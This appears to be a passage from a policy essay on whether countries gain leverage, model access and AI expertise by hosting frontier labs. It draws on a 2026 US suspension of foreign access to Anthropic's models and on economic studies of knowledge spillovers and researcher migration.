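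Governments could bargain harder, because they help control how soon a data centre can open, which developers value more than tax breaks. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. For the US data centre, a one-year delay cost about $550 million out of a total value of around $10 billion. Doubling its electricity price cost $441 million, and removing typical state tax incentives cost $338 million. The model depends on many uncertain assumptions, but its main result is easy to believe, since a site of this size could earn nearly $200 million a month at current prices.

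A government that can shorten its own approval process could offer faster approval in exchange for reserved computing time or placements for local engineers. The clearest published example of a lab promising local training is Singapore's memorandum, but it concerns an office of engineers and involves no data centre.

### Leicht's case for hosting

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks hosting a frontier lab is worthwhile for reasons largely unrelated to training local experts. Early in 2026 the Pentagon moved to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence contracts, and some Europeans suggested that the company might move to Europe. Leicht replies in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that a lab could not move, though its staff could.

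Compute is one obstacle to Anthropic leaving the United States. The company was about to gain around a million Amazon chips at a single project, while the EU's public AI supercomputers had roughly 57,000 chips between them. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in power, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site. If Anthropic left and tried to keep using its American chips from abroad, the US government could restrict its access.

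The other obstacle is that a frontier lab needs enormous amounts of capital, and American markets, where Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, are the deepest source of it. Leicht adds that a public invitation from Europe would do harm, because the company would have to reject it loudly to avoid further punishment.

He recommends that allied democracies try to attract part of several labs' operations, for three reasons. A country that hosts data centres gains leverage because it can threaten to switch them off. If a group of countries took a tenth of the world's inference capacity offline, prices would rise everywhere, much as oil exporters with single-digit shares of world supply can disturb the oil market. The same threat helps secure access to the models, since a company that broke a supply contract would risk losing the use of its local data centre. And if AI replaces many workers,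 income-tax receipts will fall while the labs' profits grow, so even a small share of the tax on those profits could matter.

The argument about leverage is the strongest of these. Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, supports it from the American side, warning that host countries could gain leverage over the United States in a diplomatic dispute. But Americans who see this danger will presumably try to limit it by keeping the most important sites at home or attaching conditions to those abroad. The EU also has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, well short of Leicht's tenth, so his argument depends on a coalition whose members would all be willing to cut off their own users. A data centre can also be a liability in wartime. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East.

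Tax revenue is less certain. Leicht concedes that a host would have to offer large discounts to compete with American rates. Revenue can also weaken the host's bargaining position, because the government comes to depend on it. Ireland gets much of its corporate tax from large technology companies, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has asked Ireland to step back from the digital laws it is steering during its EU presidency.

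Access to a lab's models is the benefit most relevant to deployment, but it is still hypothetical. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Leicht described a bargain in which a country helps a lab build a data centre and the lab guarantees that country's market the same commercial models that Americans get. He said no existing deal contains such a guarantee. The United Arab Emirates had to work hard just to persuade the US government to let it import the chips, and the negotiations in Norway took place before access had become urgent. OpenAI has since partly withdrawn from the Norwegian project and also pulled back from one in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

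Many of the countries that most want this bargain may build too slowly to get it. Leicht thinks a lab would expect a big data centre within about 18 to 24 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects take about 22 months from approval to running chips in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, but 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

### The cut-off of June 2026

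The United States soon showed host countries how insecure their access was. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

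Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A British engineer in the company's London office therefore came under the same ban as a British customer. The government of the headquarters country can bar a lab's staff in a host country from the models they work on, just as it can cut off that country's hospitals.

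Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Britain asked for an exemption. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials expected any reversal to apply worldwide, and that they had reportedly meant to force the models' withdrawal altogether, not to hurt Britain or Europe in particular.

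On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners.

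While Fable was still unavailable, Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the episode was a "red herring", because his proposed bargain promises a country the same access as the American market, which had no access at that point either. He was right about Fable, which came back everywhere at once. But foreign customers were treated equally only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans. The order's wording would have let Americans keep using the model, and a company with better identity checks could have cut off only foreign customers. Mythos 5 did return to American organisations first. For restricted models like Mythos 5, Leicht says that data centres are not enough and that allies will need to meet shared security standards.

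No country had the kind of contract he recommends, so the events of June don't show whether one would work. They do show that offices alone give little protection. A contract could not have overridden the order, though it might have given Anthropic another reason to lobby against it. The company already had plenty of reason to do so because hundreds of millions of users were cut off, and it still took eighteen days.

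Some governments concluded that they should depend less on any one supplier. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and called for countries to build and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence institute RUSI expects the cut-off to increase demand for national models and for open models that users can run themselves. Either choice requires more local expertise than buying a subscription.

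#### Leverage and expertise

A host country gains leverage over a company from assets the company cannot easily move, such as a finished data centre with its own power supply. Such a data centre may need only fifty technicians, so it brings little expertise. A research lab with 800 staff could do more for British science than any data centre, although those staff could resign and take jobs in San Francisco. The lab would also give ministers little leverage, because Google or Anthropic could move much of its work elsewhere.

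A country can still gain access to models through its expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped Anthropic examine Fable's safeguards before the launch. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute could also test Mythos 5 while the American government was limiting the model to selected American organisations. Labs give the institute access largely because its staff can find faults that matter to them, and office space or a data centre would not have qualified it for that access.

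This kind of access has proved fragile too. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Financial Times called this the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico for a senior official's explanation that "they're American companies". Both companies were expanding in London at the time.

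### When an office passes on its skills

Lin William Cong, a finance professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, argues in NTU's *Why hosting US and Chinese AI giants is only step one* (2026) that opening a sales office or a research group does not by itself transfer much capability to the host country. The host gets some jobs and tax, while the company continues to design, train and govern its technology elsewhere. Skills spread when the lab's staff work with people in local banks, hospitals, factories and universities. Without that, Cong expects an enclave of highly paid staff who serve foreign markets, while local employers can no longer afford to hire the same people.

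By this standard, an applied lab may do more for a country than a research lab that works on its own. Cong is encouraged by OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers and by Anthropic's plan to hire a regional economist in Singapore who would work with governments and academics. Cong most values people who know both AI and a field such as medicine or finance, and joint projects are more likely to produce them than a lab's internal research. Cong has an interest here as director of a new NTU institute that hopes to work with the labs, but the argument fits Cohen and Levinthal's findings about firms. A bank's staff can learn from a visiting engineer only if they already know enough to follow the work, and they learn more by taking part than by receiving a finished system.

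Working side by side does not guarantee learning, however. A forward-deployed engineer's main task is to get the customer using OpenAI's products, and the quickest way may be to build the system alone and then maintain it for a fee. The bank would then have a working system but depend more on its supplier than before. Cong recognises this danger and cites the June cut-off as a reason for banks to use several providers, keep some open models and retain enough skilled staff. One safeguard would be to require that the customer's employees can run and test the system themselves before the engineers leave.

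Cong wants governments to make this kind of collaboration a condition of entry by tying incentives, data access and subsidised computing to joint development and open publication. Singapore is better placed than most to insist on this because its government buys a great deal of AI and its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, owns a stake in Anthropic. Open publication will be the hardest term to win, since frontier labs disclose less about their models than they once did. Joint work with hospitals and banks should be easier, because the labs want those customers anyway. Even so, a country that demands too much may lose the next lab to a neighbour with easier terms, and OpenAI announced its Dublin lab only five months after the one in Singapore.

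## How knowledge leaves a lab, and what its hiring takes from local employers

Singapore's agreement with OpenAI includes training and joint research. Most knowledge leaves a lab less formally, when staff change jobs, found companies or work alongside customers and suppliers, and when outsiders copy what they can see. But a lab also hires from local employers, and in its first years it may take more from them than it gives back.

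### Routes out of the lab

Job moves carry the most tacit knowledge, because an engineer who joins a local bank remembers the experiments that failed as well as the ones that worked. Employers can delay such moves with a non-compete clause, which bars a former employee from working for a rival for a fixed period. California does not enforce these clauses, but English and Singaporean courts will if they find the terms reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff on full pay for up to a year after they stopped work, to keep them from joining a competitor. After a year, much of what an engineer knows about training models may be out of date. The clauses probably do less to keep people out of hospitals and ministries, which don't compete with the labs.

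Pay probably keeps more people from leaving a lab than the law does. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI has given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Other staff leave the office and move abroad, sometimes by transferring to the same company's headquarters in California, and their knowledge then spreads there.

Someone who founds a company can use a former employer's methods immediately. *Spillovers from foreign firms through worker mobility* (Görg and Strobl, 2002) found that productivity grew faster at manufacturers in Ghana whose owners had come straight from a multinational in the same industry. Experience in a different industry made no difference, which suggests that the owners had learned something specific to their industry. But the multinationals may also have hired people who would have run good firms anyway. An AI founder also needs chips and investors,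 which are easier to find in California than in most host countries.

Joint research can pass on knowledge without anyone changing employer, provided that the partner has people who can use it. In *The network advantage*, Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026) studied 26 Chinese regions from 2006 to 2020, linking them by the AI papers their researchers wrote together. Regions filed more AI patents when the regions they wrote papers with also filed more. Almost all the gains went to regions where privately owned Chinese firms did most of the high-tech research, while regions where state-owned or foreign firms dominated research gained effectively nothing. Strong regions may choose strong partners, which the researchers tried to correct for by using the location of leading universities founded before 1966. Patents are also a poor guide to whether a hospital, for example, uses AI well. Still,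 the result gives governments reason to doubt that joint papers with a lab will make up for a lack of local firms.

Imitating a lab hardly depends on hosting it. A company in Nairobi can study a lab's papers and products as easily as one in London, and both run into the same secrecy about how the lab trains its models. A new product also puts pressure on local competitors no matter where its maker has offices. The case for hosting therefore has to rest on contact between people.

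### What AI staff carry from firm to firm

The most direct evidence on AI job moves comes from the United States. In *AI Spillover is Different* (November 2025), Wang, Feng and Sun used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace the movement of AI staff among about 16,000 American firms. They searched job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and identified about 1.2 million AI staff, or 0.2% of all workers. They could measure the effect on sales for 3,502 listed companies.

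The researchers start with a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output (here, annual sales) to its inputs (materials, capital, AI staff and other staff). They then add a term for spillovers. For each firm, they find out which companies its AI recruits of the past five years came from, and what share of each company's workforce did AI work. They average these shares, weighting each company by the number of recruits it supplied. A firm that got three-quarters of its AI recruits from a company with 4% AI staff, and the rest from one with hardly any, would score about 3%. If firms with higher scores sell more than others in their industry with the same inputs, the researchers attribute the difference to what the recruits knew.

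The estimated coefficient is 0.005, which means that doubling a firm's score is associated with about 0.35% higher sales. It falls to 0.002 when the researchers add a similar term for recruits from other information technology (IT) jobs, which has its own coefficient of 0.005. The paper's main finding, that AI spillovers are two to three times as large as those from other IT, needs some care because it measures the effect relative to the size of the workforce. Older studies put the spillover from IT staff at 2% to 3% of productivity, but those staff were about 2% of workers, ten times the share of AI staff in this study. AI staff are roughly twice as valuable relative to their numbers, but their total benefit to the hiring firm is smaller than that of other IT staff.

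A frontier lab is an unusual source of recruits because so many of its employees work on AI. If a local firm that had always hired from companies with 1% AI staff switched to hiring from a lab with 50%, its score would rise fiftyfold. Its sales would be about 2% higher using the larger coefficient and less than 1% higher using the smaller one. This gives only a rough idea of scale, because it extrapolates well beyond the typical firm in the data.

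#### Where the recruits worked before

The benefit also seems to depend on how the previous employer was organised. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their use of prototypes and controlled experiments, and on how flat their hierarchies were. Once they included either measure, the previous employer's share of AI staff no longer mattered by itself. When they included both, only flatness mattered. Recruits from flat, experimental companies had held more varied jobs and got larger pay rises when they moved, and the firms that hired them obtained patents and trademarks faster. The researchers conclude that such companies produce generalists who can fit AI to a new employer's business.

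If so, a lab whose engineers take a project from data to customer would do more for its host than one with narrow roles. However, the study's measure of flatness is questionable. It divides the number of employees by the number of levels in the hierarchy, which is capped at twelve, so a company with 100,000 employees will look flatter than almost any start-up. The result may therefore partly reflect the advantages of hiring from big companies.

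#### Cause and effect

The study compares different firms in the same industry rather than isolating changes within each firm. It could therefore mistake good management for a spillover, since well-run firms may both sell more and attract better recruits. To address this, the researchers used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect who can move but should not directly affect the hiring firm's sales. They also tried a method based on the recruiting patterns of the companies that the staff had left. Both methods gave positive estimates, of 0.007 and 0.008. Neither method is conclusive, since a boom in AI could both raise a firm's sales and change the companies that supply its staff. The researchers themselves rely only on the direction of these estimates.

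The result also may not apply abroad, because the hiring firms are all listed American companies, which can draw on a large labour market with many AI-heavy employers. The study did not separately analyse moves from foreign companies to local ones, which matter most to a host government.

#### Who gets the staff

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (October 2026) covers Europe and Southeast Asia as well as the United States. Among listed firms that recruited AI staff from one another, the top tenth received 73.0% of the moves in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. Past hiring helped firms hire more. In Southeast Asia, a firm that had recruited twice as many AI staff as another tended to attract about 2.4 times as many new ones. But only 32% of the best-connected Southeast Asian firms kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 73%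 in the United States.

People who leave a lab may therefore go mostly to a few large employers, such as the region's platforms and banks. That is useful if those employers need them, but does little for a small manufacturer or a public hospital. Firms that rose sharply in the network were later worth about 10% more than similar firms that had not, although any gain in profits was unclear. This may be because investors and job-seekers both spotted a promising company. The study counts only moves between listed firms with headquarters in the same region. It would miss someone who left Google DeepMind for a British start-up, because Google's headquarters are in California and the start-up is not listed.

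### Older evidence on foreign companies

Most research on how foreign companies affect local firms concerns factories rather than AI labs, and the early results were discouraging. *Do Domestic Firms Benefit From Direct Foreign Investment?* (Aitken and Harrison, 1999) found that Venezuelan plants with foreign investors were more productive, but that domestically owned plants became less so. The two effects nearly cancelled out. A local firm that loses customers to a foreign one has to spread its fixed costs over fewer sales, which can outweigh anything it learns.

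The results for Britain were somewhat better. Haskel, Pereira and Slaughter (2002), in *Does Inward Foreign Direct Investment Boost the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, used data on British manufacturing from 1973 to 1992. When the foreign share of an industry rose by ten percentage points, the productivity of its domestic plants rose by about 0.5%. They estimated that this gain was worth less per foreign job than the incentives governments had paid in some well-known cases, sometimes several times less.

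Researchers then began to look at suppliers. In *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, Javorcik (2004) studied Lithuanian firms from 1996 to 2000. Firms that sold to industries with many foreign companies were more productive, and a typical increase in foreign presence among their customers was associated with a 15% rise in the firms' output. Firms that competed with foreign companies or bought from them showed no reliable gain.

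Havranek and Irsova (2011), in *Which Foreigners Are Worth Wooing?*, combined 3,626 estimates from 57 studies of how foreign presence affects local firms' productivity. Articles in the leading journals implied that suppliers became 11% more productive when foreign presence rose by ten percentage points. But imprecise negative results were almost entirely missing from those journals, probably because researchers or editors had discarded them. After correcting for this and drawing on the wider literature, they put the gain at 3% for suppliers and 0.7% for buyers, and found no significant effect on competitors. The effects differed greatly between countries, and the effect on suppliers was positive in Romania but negative in the Czech Republic.

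#### Why suppliers gain more than competitors

A foreign company has good reason to help its suppliers and to keep secrets from its competitors. Javorcik describes a Czech maker of aluminium castings that won a contract with a multinational. The multinational's staff visited for two days a month to improve the firm's quality control, and the firm then used the same methods on products for other customers. Competitors don't get this help. They may learn something by hiring the multinational's staff, but the benefit may be offset by the market share they lose to it. The usual studies measure only the net effect, so they may not detect knowledge that did reach competitors.

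Suppliers also gain from the economies of scale that large orders bring, not only from knowledge. Amiti, Duprez and colleagues (2024), in *FDI and superstar spillovers*, came closer to showing cause and effect by following individual transactions between firms. A firm's productivity rose by 8% in the three years after it began to supply a "superstar", meaning a multinational, an exporter or a large domestic company. Starting to supply a smaller firm had no comparable effect. Domestic superstars also raised their suppliers' productivity, so a country with large companies of its own may already have this benefit.

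This research gives only limited support for hosting AI labs. A car factory buys thousands of parts from local firms, but an AI office buys mostly office space and professional services. Its closest local contacts are its customers, and these studies find that local firms gain little from buying from foreign companies. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because an engineer who spends months inside a bank passes on far more than an ordinary parts seller would. Two other findings are also unfavourable. Javorcik found gains only from projects with joint local and foreign ownership, whereas labs normally own their offices outright. Havranek and Irsova found larger spillovers from investors with only a slight technological lead, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity.

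#### Workers from multinationals in Norway

The best older evidence on job moves comes from Norway. Balsvik's *Is labor mobility a channel for spillovers from multinationals?* (2009) followed 14,400 manufacturing workers who left multinationals for purely Norwegian firms between 1990 and 2000. After allowing for differences between workers, they contributed about 20% more to productivity than colleagues without such experience. Those who had spent more than three years at the multinational earned only about 5% more. The gap suggests that their new employers gained knowledge they didn't fully pay for.

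The knowledge spread slowly. *Is mobility of labour a channel for spillovers from multinationals* (Balsvik, 2006), an earlier version of the work, found that only about 1% of the multinationals' workers moved to purely domestic firms each year. AI staff change jobs more often, but many go to another foreign lab.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998, is probably the most successful case of a foreign AI lab spreading skills in its host country. Wang Jian left the lab for Alibaba, where he founded the company's cloud-computing business. Tang Xiao'ou, who had led the lab's visual computing group, co-founded SenseTime, a computer-vision company. Yin Qi interned at the lab before co-founding Megvii, a rival to SenseTime.

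In 2015 He Kaiming, Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian, all then at Microsoft, devised the residual network. This design made it possible to train much deeper neural networks, and most large models still use it in some form. All four then left Microsoft, and three of them took what they knew to young Chinese companies. Sun and Zhang went to Megvii, and Ren co-founded the self-driving company Momenta. He Kaiming joined Facebook in California.

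Much of this would have happened without Microsoft. Tang was already a professor in Hong Kong with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. China had a huge supply of engineering graduates, a fast-growing internet industry and investors willing to back it. Baidu, which became one of the country's largest AI employers, did not grow out of the lab, and neither did DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in 2025. The lab's contribution was probably largest in its early years, when a student in Beijing had few other places to do computer-vision research to an international standard.

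The conditions for spreading knowledge were also unusually good. The lab published its work openly, which frontier labs now do much less. It also took in thousands of student interns, and people who left could find well-funded employers without leaving the country. Microsoft still sometimes went to court to protect its knowledge. When Google hired the lab's founding director, Kai-Fu Lee, to run its Chinese business in 2005, Microsoft sued under a non-compete agreement, and a judge in Washington State restricted his work until the companies settled that December.

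### DeepMind's former staff

DeepMind's alumni have spread out more widely. Mustafa Suleyman, one of its three founders, started Inflection AI in California and later took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. Ioannis Antonoglou, an early engineer, co-founded Reflection AI in New York. Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral, France's best-known AI company, after working in DeepMind's Paris office, so Mistral is better evidence of the value of that office than of the London one.

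Others stayed in Britain. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, and Simon Kohl, who worked on AlphaFold, set up Latent Labs there to design proteins. Jack Kelly co-founded Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that forecasts solar power for Britain's electricity grid operator. Open Climate Fix is much smaller than the others, but it comes closest to what governments say they want from AI talent, because it brought a lab's methods to a public service.

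Lists like these favour famous people and leave out, for example, engineers who joined an insurance company or retired early. A fair test would compare people who worked at DeepMind with similar people who turned down a job there. Some of those who declined would have gone to California, which would suggest that DeepMind kept some of its hires in Britain, at least for a time. Others would have stayed in British universities, which were strong in machine learning before the company existed and had trained two of its founders.

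DeepMind is also weak evidence for inviting foreign labs, because it started as a British company and became foreign-owned only when Google bought it. Its clearest effect on London has been to help build the pool of researchers that later drew the American labs there.

### Hiring in London and Singapore

In May 2026 Anthropic was advertising London salaries of up to £630,000 a year before share options, according to City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k*. Several engineering jobs at OpenAI offered close to £450,000. Of Anthropic's 40 or so London vacancies, 12 were in AI research and engineering and seven were in sales, which suggests the office has a mix of roles. Local employers also face competition for staff who aren't researchers, since some of the sales jobs offered nearly £200,000.

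Founders told City AM that matching such pay was nearly impossible. Some start-ups now recruit outside London, and others hire physicists and mathematicians and train them in AI. This training adds to the country's supply of AI specialists, but the start-up pays for it and a lab may then hire the person away. Other AI companies add to the pressure on local employers. Constantin notes that Cursor, which makes coding tools, and the video company Runway are expanding in London too.

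Cong reports in NTU's article that Chinese technology companies in Singapore offer people with AI doctorates between S$150,000 and S$273,000, and that American labs pay about the same. Local banks and hospitals have to bid for these specialists against their own AI suppliers. A bank that loses its specialists to a supplier is also less able to judge that supplier's products.

All this is evidence of high pay and annoyed employers, but it does not show how many people the labs took from local firms or what those firms failed to build as a result. Some of the staff might otherwise have left for San Francisco. High salaries also have some benefits for the country. Someone earning £630,000 in London owes about £270,000 a year in income tax, and such pay may persuade more students to study the subject. But the tax goes to the Treasury, and a hospital that has lost its only machine-learning specialist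 will probably not receive any of it.

### How long an office takes to pay back its hiring

Suppose an office has 100 posts and never grows. It initially fills 60 of them by hiring from domestic employers, all at once. Each year 12 staff leave. If 70% of them stay in the country and join domestic employers, those employers get back 8.4 people a year. But the office replaces all 12 leavers and hires 60% of the replacements, or 7.2 people a year, from domestic employers. Those employers therefore gain 1.2 people a year overall and need 50 years to recover the original 60.

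Employers recover their loss sooner if people become more useful while they work at the lab. If each person who leaves the lab is worth one and a half ordinary specialists, the 8.4 who come back count as 12.6, the yearly gain rises to 5.4, and the employers recover their loss in about 11 years.

In general, let *h* be the share of staff hired from domestic employers, *d* the share who leave each year, *s* the share of leavers who stay in the country, and *m* how many times more useful they have become. The initial loss for each post is *h*. The yearly gain is *dsm* from leavers minus *dh* for their replacements. Dividing the loss by the gain gives the break-even time in years:

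*h* / (*d*(*sm* − *h*))

If *sm* is no larger than *h*, domestic employers never recover.

| Hired locally (*h*) | Leave each year (*d*) | Leavers who stay (*s*) | Usefulness (*m*) | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 70% | 1 | 50 |
| 60% | 12% | 70% | 1.2 | 21 |
| 60% | 12% | 70% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 60% | 18% | 70% | 1.5 | 7 |
| 60% | 12% | 40% | 1.5 | Never |
| 30% | 12% | 70% | 1.5 | 3 |

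The numbers are illustrative, but two of them have some evidence behind them. Balsvik's estimate for Norwegian manufacturing corresponds to an *m* of about 1.2. For *d*, Fortune (2025) cites a report that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. If those shares cover a full two years, between 11% and 18% of staff left each year. The true rates may be higher, since many of the people counted had joined more recently.

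Faster turnover shortens the time local employers take to catch up, as long as *sm* is greater than *h*. A lab that is good at keeping its staff may therefore benefit its host country less than hoped. The most important number is probably *s*, which is easy to overestimate because an engineer who leaves OpenAI's London office for Anthropic's stays in Britain without benefiting any British employer. If only 1% of an office's staff moved to domestic firms each year, as in Norway, *s* in the example would be about 8%, and the leavers would have to be more than seven times as useful as before for local employers ever to catch up.

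At break-even, domestic employers have also only regained their original staffing level. They will have been short of staff for the whole period, and making up for that takes as long again. An office that keeps growing, like Anthropic's in London, takes more people with each expansion, which delays the break-even date. But the example leaves out joint projects, taxes and anything else the office does for the country while its staff are still there.

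A government can improve the result most directly by lowering *h*. Halving it to 30% cuts the wait from 11 years to about three, because the office takes fewer people from local employers, both at the start and as replacements later. Hiring students lowers *h*, since no employer loses an experienced worker. The benefit is smaller if those students would have joined local firms a few months later, and larger if the prospect of a job at a lab draws more people into the field. Hiring immigrants lowers *h* more reliably, because most of them would not otherwise have worked in the country. But they may also be more likely to leave the country, which lowers *s*, especially if their visas make it hard to move from the lab to a local employer.

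## What persuades foreign researchers to move

Hiring from abroad avoids taking staff from local employers, but foreign researchers have to be persuaded to come. A researcher comparing countries will consider pay, compute, future colleagues, freedom to publish and the security of the visa, as well as whether a partner can work there and which language the children's school uses. A single problem can rule a country out, as when an engineer is offered a high salary in San Francisco but cannot get a visa.

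Researchers' priorities depend on their career stage. According to Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), a postdoctoral researcher aged about thirty worries about how soon they can have their own laboratory, how stable the funding and visa are, whether their partner can find work, and what they can fall back on if the move fails. Established researchers may care more about resources. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing. His ideas were marginal in the United States, and his Chinese origins had come to attract suspicion there.

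Many researchers will give up some pay for the freedom to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared several job offers made to the same young biologists and found that employers who let staff publish paid about 25% less. A university can therefore compete with a company that pays somewhat more, but probably not with one that pays several times as much. In a study by Miserocchi and colleagues, researchers who moved to large technology companies accepted a steep fall in how much they published.

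### Why researchers gather in a few cities

Colleagues are the hardest part of an offer for a new location to match. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the economist Enrico Moretti used American patents from 1971 to 2007 to follow individual inventors. Ten cities had about 70% of the country's computer-science inventors. Moretti found that inventors produced more patents after moving to a city with more inventors in their field. The elasticity was about 0.066, so doubling the number of inventors in a cluster raises each inventor's output by just under 5%, and a tenfold increase raises it by about 16%.

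People might move to a growing city because their careers are already taking off, so Moretti also looked at inventors who stayed in a city that shrank. Digital photography ruined Kodak, the main employer in Rochester, New York, and the city's high-tech cluster lost about half its inventors between 1996 and 2007. Those who stayed and worked for other firms, outside photography, became about 21% less productive than similar inventors elsewhere.

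The concentration of AI researchers reinforces itself because they do better work in a large cluster, employers there can pay them more, and each arrival makes the cluster more attractive to the next person. A large cluster also makes moving less risky. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, and finding one is much easier in San Francisco than in a city with one AI employer.

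A 16% disadvantage is far smaller than the pay gap between a European university and a frontier lab, so a smaller cluster still has a chance. But patents are a poor measure of AI research, and Moretti's data predate the time when a few companies held most of the chips and kept their methods secret. This has probably made it more valuable to be near them. A government with money for fifty recruits would be sensible to put most of them in one or two cities. Huxiu points to Zurich, Hangzhou and Boston's Kendall Square as places where universities, laboratories and companies are within commuting distance of each other.

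### What governments can offer

| Tool | What it changes for the researcher | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Fast visa | Delay and the risk of refusal | Pay, compute, colleagues |
| Research grant | Independence, staff and equipment | Usually salary, and the job after the grant ends |
| Tax relief | Take-home pay | The work itself |
| Salary supplement | Pay, in a university or public body | Compute and colleagues |
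| Guaranteed compute | Which experiments are possible | Pay and family life |
| Recruiting a whole team | Colleagues, from the first day | The local cluster outside the team |

#### Visas

Canada has the clearest evidence that a fast visa can attract applicants. In July 2023 it offered open work permits of up to three years to people who held H-1B visas in the United States, without requiring a Canadian job offer. The program reached its limit of 10,000 applications within two days. Most of the applicants were presumably engineers and other technology workers, since few H-1B holders are leading researchers. People worried about their American visas could also apply as a precaution, without committing to move.

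A popular permit did not protect Canada's position for long. The consultancy BCG (2026), which tracks 221 million people with degrees, finds that Canada fell from the top three destinations for highly skilled workers to seventh in 2025, the largest loss of share among major destinations. By then, Canada had been cutting immigration generally. It has since set out to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad.

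Britain's Global Talent visa requires no job offer, but in 2025 it cost nearly £6,000 for five years, mostly for a compulsory health charge, and each family member paid about the same. Chatham House thinks that Britain's universities and the English language give it an advantage over rivals such as Germany and Japan. The upfront cost weakens that advantage for a postdoctoral researcher with two children. A frontier lab can easily pay it for a recruit, so the cost mainly hurts universities and small firms.

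#### Grants and compute

The European Research Council offers researchers who move to Europe up to €2 million to set up a laboratory, on top of a normal grant. France's scheme has funded 46 researchers, 41 of whom came from the United States, according to Huxiu. So grants can move established scientists in small numbers, though some of the 46 might have come anyway, and the French scheme covers many fields besides AI. Huxiu also notes that European salaries are low and permanent posts are scarce, and grants don't change either of these.

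Britain's Global Talent Fund, announced in 2025, aims to bring in 60 to 80 researchers, counting members of their teams, for £54 million over five years. That is about £770,000 per person, including research costs. In Anthropic's best-paid London jobs, a year's salary is almost as much.

These sums are even smaller relative to the cost of compute. At an assumed price of €2.50 an hour for one advanced chip, the €2 million European supplement would buy 800,000 chip-hours. That is enough for about three training runs like the one Hugging Face planned for SmolLM3, at roughly 280,000 chip-hours each, with nothing left for staff. A guaranteed share of a public supercomputer could be worth more to an AI researcher than the grant, and would cost the government little extra if the machine already has spare capacity. However, there seems to be no good study of whether such guarantees persuade researchers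 to move.

#### Tax relief and higher pay

Tax relief has the strongest evidence of these tools, though none of it is specific to AI. *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2014) studies a Danish scheme, introduced in 1991, that let well-paid new arrivals pay a low flat rate of income tax for three years. The number of highly paid foreigners in Denmark doubled relative to the number who earned slightly too little to qualify. The comparison is convincing because anything else that made Denmark more attractive would have affected both groups.

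*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) found that when foreign inventors could keep 10% more of each extra pound they earned in a country, the number of top foreign inventors working there rose by about 10%. Top domestic inventors hardly responded. Inventors responded less to taxes if their company did much of its research in the country, which suggests that a strong local research base can make up for high taxes.

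Tax relief does little for students and badly paid postdoctoral researchers, who pay less tax to begin with. Some of it also goes to people who would have come anyway, and a country can lose its advantage when its neighbours copy the scheme.

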